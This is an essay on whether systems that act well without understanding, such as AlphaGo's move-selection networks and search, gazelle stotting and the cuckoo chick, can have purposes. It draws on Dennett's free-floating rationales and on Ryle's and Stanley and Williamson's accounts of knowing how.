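# Can a system that acts well without understanding its reasons have purposes? AlphaGo, evolved organisms and the meaning of "knowing what to do"

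## The question, and how AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. The program is a convenient test case for the old philosophical question of whether something can act for a purpose without understanding why its actions are good.

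The physicist Sean Carroll (2020) used AlphaGo as an example in *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*, an episode of his podcast. About half an hour in, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that gazelles make high, strenuous leaps when a lion chases them, and that there is a good reason for the leaps but the gazelle does not know it. Carroll replied that AlphaGo is in more or less the same position when it places a stone, because it knows what to do but couldn't tell you why. Dennett agreed and added the example of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in living cells. Every part of the ribosome's job has a rationale, he said, but the ribosome does not know it, and no agent had worked it out before molecular biologists did.

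The comparison took about ten seconds, and neither man argued for it. It raises several questions. Was there a reason for AlphaGo's move, something that made it a good move? Did AlphaGo have that reason, in the way that a person has a reason for what she does? Did it have a goal? If so, was the goal its own or only DeepMind's? Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't commit us to answering yes to the others. If Dennett is right about the ribosome, there are excellent reasons for the way it works, but the ribosome doesn't have those reasons itself. A hired negotiator pursues a goal and fully understands it, but may care about it only because of the fee.

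Some definitions help to keep the questions apart. A *purpose*, in the broadest sense, is what a thing or an action is for. A *function* is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function is to pump blood, though the heart does not pursue anything by pumping. A *goal* is an outcome that a whole system pursues by adjusting what it does. Dennett's stock example, which he repeated to Carroll, is the thermostat, which senses the temperature and turns the heating on or off to keep it where someone set it. Philosophers disagree about whether so simple a device really has a goal or the word is just convenient. A *rationale* is the consideration that makes a behaviour a good one, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The gazelle's leaps have a rationale. Dennett calls a rationale *free-floating* when it explains why a behaviour exists although neither the behaving system nor any designer represented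 it. An *agent's reason* is a consideration that the agent itself acts on. A woman who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has an agent's reason, and she may put the umbrella back if you show her that the forecast was yesterday's. By contrast, Dennett remarked to Carroll that you can't argue a bear out of what it is doing.

Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why", "how come?" and "what for?", according to Poole's *How nature created consciousness* (2017), a review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. "Why is the road wet?" is a "how come?" question, and the answer is that it rained. "Why does the road slope towards the gutter?" is a "what for?" question, and the answer is drainage. We can ask both questions about a move in Go. AlphaGo cannot answer either in words, but its engineers can answer the first in great detail, and those details affect how one answers the second.

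### The game and the networks

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. A player who occupies the last empty point next to an opposing stone, or next to a connected group of them, captures it and takes it off the board. At the end, the player whose stones surround more territory wins. Those are nearly all the rules, but the game is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10 to the power of 360 possible sequences, too many for any computer to go through. Chess programs had dealt with this problem by looking some way ahead and scoring the resulting position with a formula, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go.

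Silver, Huang and colleagues replaced the formula with neural networks in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (*Nature*, 2016). A neural network is a very large function with adjustable numerical settings, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. AlphaGo's *policy network* takes a board position and assigns each legal move a probability of being played. Its *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. The policy network lets the program ignore most moves in a position, and the value network lets it stop looking ahead long before the game ends.

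The policy network began as an imitator. The team collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server, each position paired with the move that the human had chosen. This is *supervised learning*, training on examples labelled with the correct output, where "correct" means only "what the human did". Each training step changed the weights so as to make the human's move more probable:

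Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Here s is the position, a is the human's move, p(a|s) is the probability the network gives that move, and σ stands for the network's weights. After about three weeks of training, the network picked the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not been trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

So far winning had played no part, except in so far as the humans were trying to win. The next stage was *reinforcement learning*, training by reward that depends on the consequences of the system's own outputs. The team made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward, z, came only at the end of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the update was the earlier one multiplied by the reward:

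Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

with ρ for the weights of the copy and a now standing for the move that the copy itself had made. After a win, every move that the network had made in that game became slightly more probable, and after a loss slightly less. A blunder in a game that the network went on to win therefore got credit along with the good moves, and only over a great many games (the team ran 10,000 batches of 128) do the good moves come out ahead. The result was a much better player. It beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move and the network did not look ahead at all.

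Silver and colleagues describe this stage as adjusting the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games". Google's *AlphaGo*, the January 2016 post announcing the work, says "our goal is to beat the best human players, not just mimic them". In the *Nature* paper, the goal is something training can move the policy towards, while in the post it is plainly the company's. Both ways of speaking are natural, and whether such training gives a network a goal or only serves its makers' goal depends on what a goal is.

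The reward did visibly affect how AlphaGo plays. A win earned +1 whether the margin was half a point or fifty. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* gives the example that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Human players rarely make that choice, and when AlphaGo was ahead, its moves often seemed slack to them.

The value network, which was trained last, predicts the result of a game from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games. Because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the retrained policy network play itself, took one position from each of 30 million separate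 games, and trained the value network on those. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, a gap too small for the network to have been relying on memorised games.

### The search

Before choosing a move, AlphaGo carries out a *tree search*, exploring possible continuations rather than simply playing the move the policy network rates most probable. For each move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has passed through the move so far. Q is the average of the estimates from those visits, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

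A single simulation starts from the position on the board and follows, at every step, the move for which this sum is highest:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total covers all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that the designers choose. Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the sum is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy network finds probable and shrinks as the visits to a move add up. The search therefore starts by concentrating on moves that a strong human would consider, and later relies on the results of its simulations. When the path reaches the edge of the tree, the value network estimates the winner from there. At the same time, a much smaller and cruder policy plays the game out to the end, taking 2 microseconds per move instead of the full network's 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses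 the average to update Q and N for every move on the path before starting the next simulation. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest Q, because a few freak estimates can distort an average.

The policy network that supplies P was trained only on human games, to imitate the players' moves, so P is in effect a forecast of what a strong human would play. A version retrained by self-play was the stronger player, but the search worked better with the weaker one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the retrained network concentrates on a single best one.

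An example with two candidate moves and invented numbers makes the rule easier to follow. Move A is natural, with P = 0.5, and move B is strange, with P = 0.01. We set c to 2 and ignore all other moves. The search has run 100 simulations, all through A, and A's average is 0.10, a 55% chance of winning. B has had no visits, so its Q counts as 0, an even game. We also assume that when the search tries B, B's estimates average 0.30, a 65% chance of winning, and that neither average changes later.

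| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.099 = 0.199 | 0 + 0.200 = 0.200 | B |
| 101 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.100 = 0.200 | 0.30 + 0.100 = 0.400 | B |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 + 0.140 = 0.240 | 0.30 + 0.003 = 0.303 | B |
| 1,000 | about 160 | about 840 | about 0.30 | about 0.30 | search ends: play B |

The search first visits B only because A's bonus has shrunk while B's has grown. After that, it keeps returning to B because of B's own results. The policy network gave B one-fiftieth of A's probability, and that figure never changed, but it only delayed B's first visit.

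If B's probability were 1 in 10,000 instead, on the same assumptions its first visit would come after about 260,000 simulations. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, wondered whether the search might never have tried a move that improbable, and found nothing in the *Nature* paper to guarantee that every legal move gets even one evaluation. But if A's average were slightly negative, say −0.05, B would get its first visit after about 350 simulations. So this kind of search finds improbable moves mainly when the likelier ones score badly, or when it has a lot of time.

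This combination was far stronger than any earlier Go program. In a tournament against other programs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games while running on a single machine. In October 2015, a larger version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. DeepMind kept improving the program for five months before it played Lee Sedol.

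### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played Black. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They usually make it one line lower, because from the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the documentary about the match, records the reactions. One person thought the move was a mistake. Another said that humans would never play it because it is bad, but added, "We don't know why," so the human judgment came without a reason too. Lee, who had left the room to smoke, thought for more than twelve minutes when he came back, and he lost the game. AlphaGo had arrived at the move by calculating probabilities. Yet Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying later that he had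 thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine based on probability calculation, and that this move changed his mind.

Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would have chosen the move, which prompted one of the developers to look inside the program. In the film, the developer describes finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human player would have played it. Google gave the same figure in its statement after the match. The developer interprets this as AlphaGo agreeing with the commentators and knowing that the move was extremely unlikely.

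That interpretation overstates what the number shows. The number is the P of the search rule, or something very close to it, since the published design rescales the policy network's probabilities before the search uses them. It comes from a network trained to predict human moves, and AlphaGo computes one like it for every legal move in every position that it expands. A low P counts against a move, so AlphaGo chose move 37 despite its low probability, not because the move was original. A low P also doesn't distinguish AlphaGo's style of play from a human's, since Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one that AlphaGo lost.

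Silver and colleagues print a full readout from AlphaGo for a position in an informal game against Fan Hui. It shows the value network's estimate for each possible next position, the averages from the search, the policy network's probabilities and the share of simulations that went to each move. It also shows the line of play that the search visited most, which is in effect a prediction of how the game will continue. Fan Hui did not make the reply AlphaGo had predicted, but in his comments after the game he said he preferred the predicted move to his own. In the match against Lee, these predicted lines were typically more than fifty moves long, according to a member of the team in the film.

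Nothing in that list gives a reason for the move, such as "this stone connects the left side with the centre", and the program cannot produce such a sentence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written, as Scientific American points out, so one could at least ask those people what the rules were for. AlphaGo's knowledge of Go is almost all in its weights. Researchers have run experiments to test whether anything in the weights of such networks corresponds to the concepts that Go or chess players use.

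AlphaGo "couldn't tell you why" it chose a move, but it did hold information that bears on why. A little later in the conversation, Carroll suggested that attaching a reason to the gazelle's leaps means that if gazelles did not leap, the lions would chase them, and that this is true even if the gazelles don't know it. Dennett accepted that. AlphaGo's search tree contains comparisons of much the same form: if the program plays one move, the estimate is higher than if it plays another. The program works these out before it moves, and the move depends on them. A ribosome contains nothing like this. So Carroll's comparison fits the policy network on its own, which goes straight from the position to a move, better than it fits the whole program. However, the tree contains nothing about the position that would explain why one estimate is higher than another.

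People offered explanations of that sort afterwards. One speaker in the film remarks that with move 37 all the stones already on the board began to work together, like a network. That answers "what for?" and may well be right, though the speaker already knew how the game had gone. There is some independent evidence that the move had a good rationale, whatever it was. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the position with a later program, KataGo, which would have inserted one exchange of moves first and then played the same move. KataGo works on similar principles, so it could share a mistake with AlphaGo, but its training was different.

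AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Programs of this kind now play well above the best humans in all three games, at least in ordinary play, and anyone can run a free one on a home computer.

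## Reasons that no one has thought of: the case of evolved behaviour

When a fox comes near its nest, a plover may flutter away along the ground, trailing one wing as if it were broken. The fox follows, the plover flies off once the fox is far enough from the nest, and the chicks survive. In a 1983 paper, *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett wrote out the reasoning a plover would need to plan this trick: its chicks can't defend themselves, the predator will find them unless something distracts it, and the predator would chase the plover instead if it thought the plover couldn't fly. Few people believe that a plover thinks any of this, but the reasoning still explains the display well, because each step states a fact about predators, chicks or wings, and the display would probably never have spread if those facts had been different.

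The plover's display has a free-floating rationale because its benefit explains the behaviour, which in evolved creatures happens through natural selection. A benefit that did not explain the behaviour would not be enough. Dennett made this distinction in a reply to the journalist Robert Wright, who believed he had got Dennett to concede that evolution as a whole shows signs of purpose. Dennett wrote that the development of an embryo has a purpose of a sort, because selection has optimised it over a very long time. He saw no sign of any such process in the growth of life on Earth, which he said has no purpose and happens "because it can happen".

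People also do things for reasons they have never thought of. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) counts most of what we do in this class, from digesting a meal to moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob. Dennett gave Carroll a less obvious example, conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that when I tell you something, I intend you to believe it and to recognise that I intend this. Small children talk well long before they could think anything so complicated. Dennett thinks that Grice found the rationale of communication, and that speakers don't need to know it.

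Robert MacKenzie, a Victorian critic of Darwin, complained that on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He meant this to show that the theory was absurd. Dennett thought that MacKenzie had described the theory exactly and that the theory is true. He took the title of his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* from the complaint, and compared Darwin's theory with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

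### Why gazelles leap

Gazelles and some other hoofed animals spring straight up with stiff legs and all four feet off the ground, often while a predator is chasing them. Biologists call this stotting or pronking. It looks like a mistake, since it takes time and energy the animal could use to run and makes the animal easier to see.

Why Evolution Is True's *antelope pronking* (2013), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, lists nine explanations for stotting, and Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts* (1986) puts the number at eleven or more. Simple observations count against some of them. If stotting served to attract mates, we would expect it mostly from one sex and around mating, but both sexes do it, and they do it when hunted. Play doesn't explain why adults stot in front of predators. If the leaps helped gazelles escape quickly over obstacles, they should be most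 useful when the predator is close, but Thomson's gazelles don't stot once it is within about 40 metres. Stotting could be an alarm call to the herd, though this would probably evolve only where herd members are close relatives. Gazelles may also leap to see over tall grass, to startle or confuse the hunter, or, when very young, to tell their mothers that something has disturbed them.

The two best-supported explanations both treat the leap as a signal to the predator. It could signal that the prey has seen the predator, which matters to a hunter that relies on surprise, or that the prey is too fit to be caught, which matters to one that relies on stamina. Dennett gave Carroll the second explanation.

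A signal of fitness raises an obvious problem, because a weak gazelle would gain by giving it too. The biologist Rufus Johnstone studied when such signals stay honest, and Times Higher Education's *Why leaping gazelles are too game for dinner* sums up the result of his mathematical models: a signal that is expensive to produce is probably honest. Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose that wild dogs catch 10% of the strong gazelles that they chase and 50% of the weak ones. Stotting first uses up some of the head start and raises these figures to 12% and 80%. The dogs chase 40% of the gazelles that run at once, but only 30% of those that stot. The chance of dying is then:

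| | Runs at once | Stots first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong gazelle | 0.40 × 0.10 = 4.0% | 0.30 × 0.12 = 3.6% |
| Weak gazelle | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% |

Stotting benefits strong gazelles but not weak ones. The dogs also benefit from preferring animals that don't stot, since those are mostly weak. This balance lasts only if the dogs keep chasing some stotters. If they chased only 20% of them, a weak gazelle would do better by stotting too (16% against 20%), and the display would soon carry no information. If weak gazelles simply can't leap that high, the signal is honest even without the extra penalty, and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith thought this was closer to the truth.

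No gazelle or dog has to do this arithmetic. It is harder to see how the signal began, because the first gazelle that stotted would only have slowed itself down in front of a predator to which the leap meant nothing. Tomasik's best guess, in *How Do Signals Evolve?*, is that fitter gazelles were already jumpier, and cheetahs that happened to pick out the less jumpy ones caught more. Once cheetahs did that, a gazelle that exaggerated its jumpiness would have had an advantage. If something like this is right, neither side understood the signal at any stage.

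### What the field studies found

Science Frontiers reports that Tim Caro saw Thomson's gazelles stot, or leap into the air, on more than 200 occasions. Cheetahs gave up more hunts when the gazelle stotted, and those that gave chase anyway were far less likely to kill it. Caro concluded in 1986 that the leap signals to the cheetah that the gazelle has seen it. He thought the evidence was too thin to support or refute the idea that the leaps advertise health. A gazelle that notices a cheetah early has both time to stot and a good head start, so the head start alone might account for many of the escapes.

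In a study published in 1988, Clare FitzGibbon and J. H. Fanshawe compared gazelles' responses to different predators and followed wild dogs on their hunts. Gazelles were far more likely to stot at wild dogs, which run their prey down over long distances, than at cheetahs, which stalk. The dogs picked out gazelles that stotted at lower rates than the ones they passed over. Among the gazelles they chased, those that escaped were more likely to have stotted, and stotted for longer, than those that died. Gazelles stotted less in the dry season, when they are probably in worse condition.

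These results fit the hypothesis that stotting signals fitness, but some support it more than others. Gazelles that escaped had stotted more, but this would also be expected if strong animals both leap and run better and the dogs ignored the leaping. The dogs' choice of gazelles is more important evidence, because the hypothesis requires predators to respond to the display. Even so, the dogs might have been reacting to another sign of weakness that accompanies feeble stotting, such as a poor gait. Ruling that out would require changing how much a gazelle stots without changing its health.

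Why Evolution Is True calls the data from the wild dogs scanty and the results barely significant. It finds no highly convincing explanation of stotting, but leans towards the view that it signals "I have seen you" to the predator. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe were less critical, as was Maynard Smith, who accepted that stotting signals fitness. Both signals may be real, and their relative importance may depend on the predator.

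Dennett told Carroll that gazelles show off to lions, that "the lions believe them", and that the evidence is pretty clear. But Caro's evidence concerns cheetahs, and FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's concerns wild dogs. Lions also fit the story poorly. In *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles*, FitzGibbon (1994) groups them with cheetahs as stalking predators. She found that gazelles often walk towards a stalking predator they have detected and follow it, for 14 minutes on average and once for 72, but rarely approach a predator that runs its prey down. So the message "I can outrun you" suits wild dogs, while a gazelle facing a lion is more likely to be concerned with keeping it from getting close unseen.

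The example works if wild dogs replace the lions. His confidence that the reasons are clear is harder to defend, since biologists have disagreed about them for decades. But the disagreement helps him in one way, because if people can be wrong about the rationale of the leaps, and can collect evidence about it, then the rationale isn't just whatever an observer finds natural to say.

### The cuckoo chick

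The young cuckoo, another of Dennett's examples, is a clearer case. A common cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and leaves it there. The chick usually hatches before the host's own eggs. Within a day or two, still naked and blind, it works its way under an egg, balances it in a hollow on its back, climbs backwards up the side of the nest and tips the egg over the rim, repeating this until it is alone. Edward Jenner described this behaviour in 1788 and noticed that the hollow fills in after about twelve days.

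The cuckoo chick benefits from pushing the eggs out because its foster parents then have only it to feed. It can't have learned to do this. It has never seen another bird push an egg out, its parents are gone, and the extra food arrives only after the eggs are on the ground. One could still suspect that gazelles partly learn to stot, although the post on Why Evolution Is True shows a three-week-old dama gazelle stotting in captivity, where it had presumably never had to escape from anything.

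The obvious rationale for pushing eggs out of a nest, that fewer rivals means more food, is false for cowbirds. Cowbird chicks also grow up in other birds' nests, but they usually leave the host's chicks alone. Rebecca Kilner and colleagues found in 2004 that cowbird chicks grew better with two foster siblings than with none, because the parents brought more food to a noisier nest and the cowbird took more than its share. Whether the rationale holds for a species depends on how the foster parents that raise its chicks behave.

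### Are these really reasons?

The argument for reasons without reasoners, with the cuckoo as the example, goes like this:

1. Cuckoo chicks push eggs out because doing so benefited earlier cuckoo chicks.
2. That benefit is a reason for pushing eggs out.
3. No cuckoo ever represented this reason, and neither did any designer.
4. So there was a reason for the behaviour before anyone thought of it.

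Critics object to the claim that the benefit explains the behaviour, and to calling the benefit a reason. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that no cuckoo or designer had the reason in mind.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought that biologists claim such explanations far too easily. Their 1979 paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* takes its title from the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are by-products of this kind. They also complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness fails, biologists think up another. The eleven explanations of stotting look like an example of this. One reader of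 *Why Evolution Is True* suggested that stotting is a useless by-product of the genes that make a gazelle swerve at speed.

In his 1983 paper, subtitled *The "Panglossian Paradigm" Defended*, Dennett argued that assuming a behaviour has a good rationale is a way to generate hypotheses, which biologists then have to test. That seems a fair account of what happened with stotting. The suggestion about swerving gives no reason to expect gazelles to stot more at wild dogs than at cheetahs, or to stop when the predator is within 40 metres. The signalling hypotheses are at least attempts to explain such differences. It is also hard to believe that the hollow in the cuckoo chick's back is a by-product, when it is there for just those days when there are eggs to carry. Gould and Lewontin's warning is a good reason to doubt many particular rationales, including some of Dennett's, but it doesn't follow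 that no behaviour has one.

Jerry Fodor's objection would apply even with perfect field data. Around a frog's pond, nearly all the small dark things that move are flies, so the same frogs survive whether we describe selection as favouring snapping at flies or snapping at small dark moving things. A human breeder can intend to select for one property and not the other, but natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor concluded that nothing in the process makes it selection for one rather than the other. If he was right, then when two properties always occur together, no fact about selection could make one rather than the other the rationale of a behaviour. He developed the argument at length with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

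The usual answer relies on causes. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them *for* their size, because size is what let them through. We can draw this distinction without appealing to intentions. In the same way, flies nourished the frogs' ancestors because flies are food, not because they are small and dark.

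This answer works when only one of the two properties is causally relevant and the other merely accompanies it. It works less well when both contribute at different points, as they do with the frog, whose eye responds to small dark things and whose stomach needs food. Dennett was willing to accept that in such cases there may be no further fact about which description gives the real rationale. That is consistent, but a person who shoots at what she takes to be a deer can usually tell us that she wanted a deer and not just anything brown. If free-floating rationales are less definite than that, they are less like a person's reasons than the shared word "reason" suggests.

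John Searle objects to the word "purpose" itself. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he considered a plant that turns its leaves towards the sun. He replaced the claim that it does so in order to survive with two statements: a growth hormone makes the leaves turn, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Together these explain why such plants exist, without mentioning anything a plant is trying to do. On this view, Darwin showed how to explain nature without purposes, leaving a history of causes that we describe *as if* there were a purpose.

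Dennett could agree with both of Searle's statements. He wanted to keep talking about reasons because a description of the hormone leaves something out. If sunlight stopped being useful to plants, the hormone would keep turning their leaves for a while. Over many generations the turning would probably disappear, since it uses resources, but only someone who knows what it is good for would expect that. Likewise, if every wild dog began to ignore stotting, we should expect gazelles to stot less in the distant future, unless the leaps also deter cheetahs. Searle can correctly reply that all of these predictions follow from facts about which organisms leave offspring, without the word "reason", but those facts are what Dennett calls the rationale.

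At this level, much of the quarrel is about vocabulary, as Dennett more or less admitted. In his reply to Wright, he suggested "quasi-purpose" or even "pseudo-purpose" for what evolution produces before there are minds, and said he didn't care which term people used to distinguish it from conscious, foresighted human purposes. He applied the same idea to our own cells, which he called "purposeful but clueless" about why they do what they do. But he insisted that quasi-purposes developed by degrees into purposes like ours, and that our purposes are still the work of clueless cells. Searle thought human intentions have something that no amount of as-if purpose adds up to. Studying gazelles can't settle that dispute, because the two philosophers could agree about everything gazelles do and how they came to do it.

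### How far the parallel with AlphaGo holds

Carroll's comparison of AlphaGo with the gazelle is largely apt. Evolution and AlphaGo's self-play both kept whatever accompanied success, with no record of why it worked. A gazelle that survives passes on its useless habits with its useful ones, just as the blunders in AlphaGo's won games got credit along with the good moves. In both cases, separating the useful from the useless takes a very large number of trials, and people who then ask what the behaviour is good for have to work it out themselves.

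*Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) applies Dennett's term directly to reinforcement learning. The team trained software agents by reward to carry out tasks in a small simulated world. In one task the agent has to use a knife to eat a chicken, but another animal will eat the chicken at once if it sees the agent pick up the knife. The agent has to get rid of the animal first, and the team compares this with the cuckoo. They also tried to recognise each task from the sequence of events alone, using a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match. Their template for this task scored 0.15 on new examples of the same task and 0.20 on examples of an ordinary chicken meal. The sequences were nearly the same even though one included a killing with its own rationale, which is partly why the team wanted a method that infers what the agent's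 actions are for.

However, there are several differences between selection and training:

| | The gazelle's leap | AlphaGo's play |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | a population, over many generations | the weights of a few networks, over weeks |
| Where the changes came from | genetic variation, regardless of its usefulness | a calculation of which change would make good results more likely |
| What counted as success | leaving offspring | matching human moves, then winning |
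| Who chose that standard | no one | DeepMind |
| What failure costs | often the animal's life | a lost game, or an adjustment to the weights |

The first two rows mean that training isn't natural selection in the strict sense. Dennett uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's definition, quoted in The New York Review of Books, on which a population changes because its members vary, the variation makes them reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit it. AlphaGo's network played against a pool of its own earlier versions, but those versions did not compete to leave descendants. Instead, one network changed step by step, which is closer to an animal learning during its life than to a lineage evolving. This difference doesn't by itself prevent AlphaGo's play from having a free-floating rationale, since a person can also acquire a good habit by trial and error without noticing what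 is good about it. But anyone who bases an account of purpose on evolution has to decide whether learning counts too.

Stotting also differs from AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in that it has happened countless times before. Today's gazelles leap because earlier leaps were useful. Nobody had ever rewarded AlphaGo for move 37, because the position had almost certainly never occurred before. Training had shaped general tendencies to judge positions and propose moves, and the search applied them to this board. So a rationale such as "this stone makes the others work together" cannot explain the move in the way that deterring wild dogs explains stotting. It could explain the move only indirectly, if the networks had come to favour stones of that kind because they tend to lead to wins.

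Whether the rationale of AlphaGo's play was free-floating also depends on which part of it we consider. DeepMind's engineers had thought of winning, since they wrote it into the reward, but they had not thought of whatever made move 37 good. The ordinary moves are more complicated, because the policy network had learned to propose moves by imitating strong human players, many of whom had reasons for their moves and could have explained them. When AlphaGo copied a standard reply in the corner, it was often copying something a person had worked out, whereas no gazelle worked out stotting for others to copy. AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to copy, is closer to the gazelle in this respect, although DeepMind still chose its reward.

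## Knowing what to do without being able to say why

Carroll said that AlphaGo knows what to do but couldn't tell you why. Its inability to explain might seem to cast doubt on whether it knows, since a player who knows that a move is right can usually give some reason for it. But people use "know" very loosely. In the same conversation, Dennett said that the ribosomes in our cells have a job to do and know how to do it. This was a figure of speech if all knowledge consists in grasping facts. But if some knowledge is simply competence, a reliable ability to do the right thing, he may have meant it almost literally, and it would matter much less that AlphaGo can't explain itself.

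### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing facts. He was attacking the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers a principle and then applies it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all on demand but still plays stupidly. Similarly, Go players have a proverb that your opponent's best point is also yours. A beginner can learn the proverb in a few seconds but may need years to learn to see which point that is on a given board.

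The main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable principle, and does this intelligently.
2. Considering a principle is something people do well or badly. A fool may think of the wrong one, or think of the right one and not see how it applies.
3. So, by step 1, the considering needs an earlier piece of intelligent considering to guide it.
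4. That one needs another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition is false.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about instruction sheets. To follow a sheet for putting in a screw, you have to know how to use a screwdriver. If every skill came from instructions, using the screwdriver would require a second sheet, and following that one would require a third. Ryle concluded that we exercise intelligence directly in what we do. A good chess player follows tactical principles without thinking of them, as we look through our glasses without looking at them.

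AlphaGo's design shows how the regress can stop. The tree search is a sort of considering, but the policy network determines which moves it considers first, and does so without comparing anything. If each search needed another search to determine where to begin, AlphaGo could never make a move. So the fact that AlphaGo consults no principles of Go is not a good reason to deny that it knows how to play.

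Philosophers disagree about how much more the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* separates its premises, including that a person must contemplate a fact before using her knowledge of it. The philosopher Carl Ginet rejected this premise. When I leave a room, I use my knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but I don't formulate that thought. If he is right, knowing how to do something could still consist in knowing facts, as long as we don't have to contemplate them first. Some scholars think Ryle only meant to deny that we must contemplate facts before acting on them.

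Julia Tanney finds this reply unsatisfying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. If something in us applies the stored fact correctly and automatically, we still don't know why it does so correctly, which is what the stored fact was supposed to explain. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it doesn't show that people who know how to do things have no such facts stored.

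### Knowing a fact in a practical way

In their 2001 article *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that Ryle had attacked. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives a simplified version of their definition. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

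A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire may need a moment to realise that they are his own. The fact is the same throughout, but he jumps only when he thinks of the trousers as his. Stanley and Williamson think there is likewise a practical way of thinking about a method, which differs from merely seeing that someone uses it.

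They need this clause because otherwise knowing how would be too easy. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells me that I could swim that way too. I now know a relevant fact, but I still don't know how to swim. Or suppose an accomplice reads a computer's moves to a Go player through an earpiece. At every turn she knows that a particular move is good, and she may win the tournament without knowing how to play Go.

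Critics complain that nobody has explained what a practical mode of presentation is without relying on the notion of knowing how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes doesn't solve the problem anyway. The most concrete proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes from Carlotta Pavese, who models them on computer programs. On her account, thinking of a task practically means breaking it into steps one can already carry out. AlphaGo would meet this condition, since its program breaks "choose a move" into arithmetic that its processors can do, but every working program does something similar, including one that prints the alphabet.

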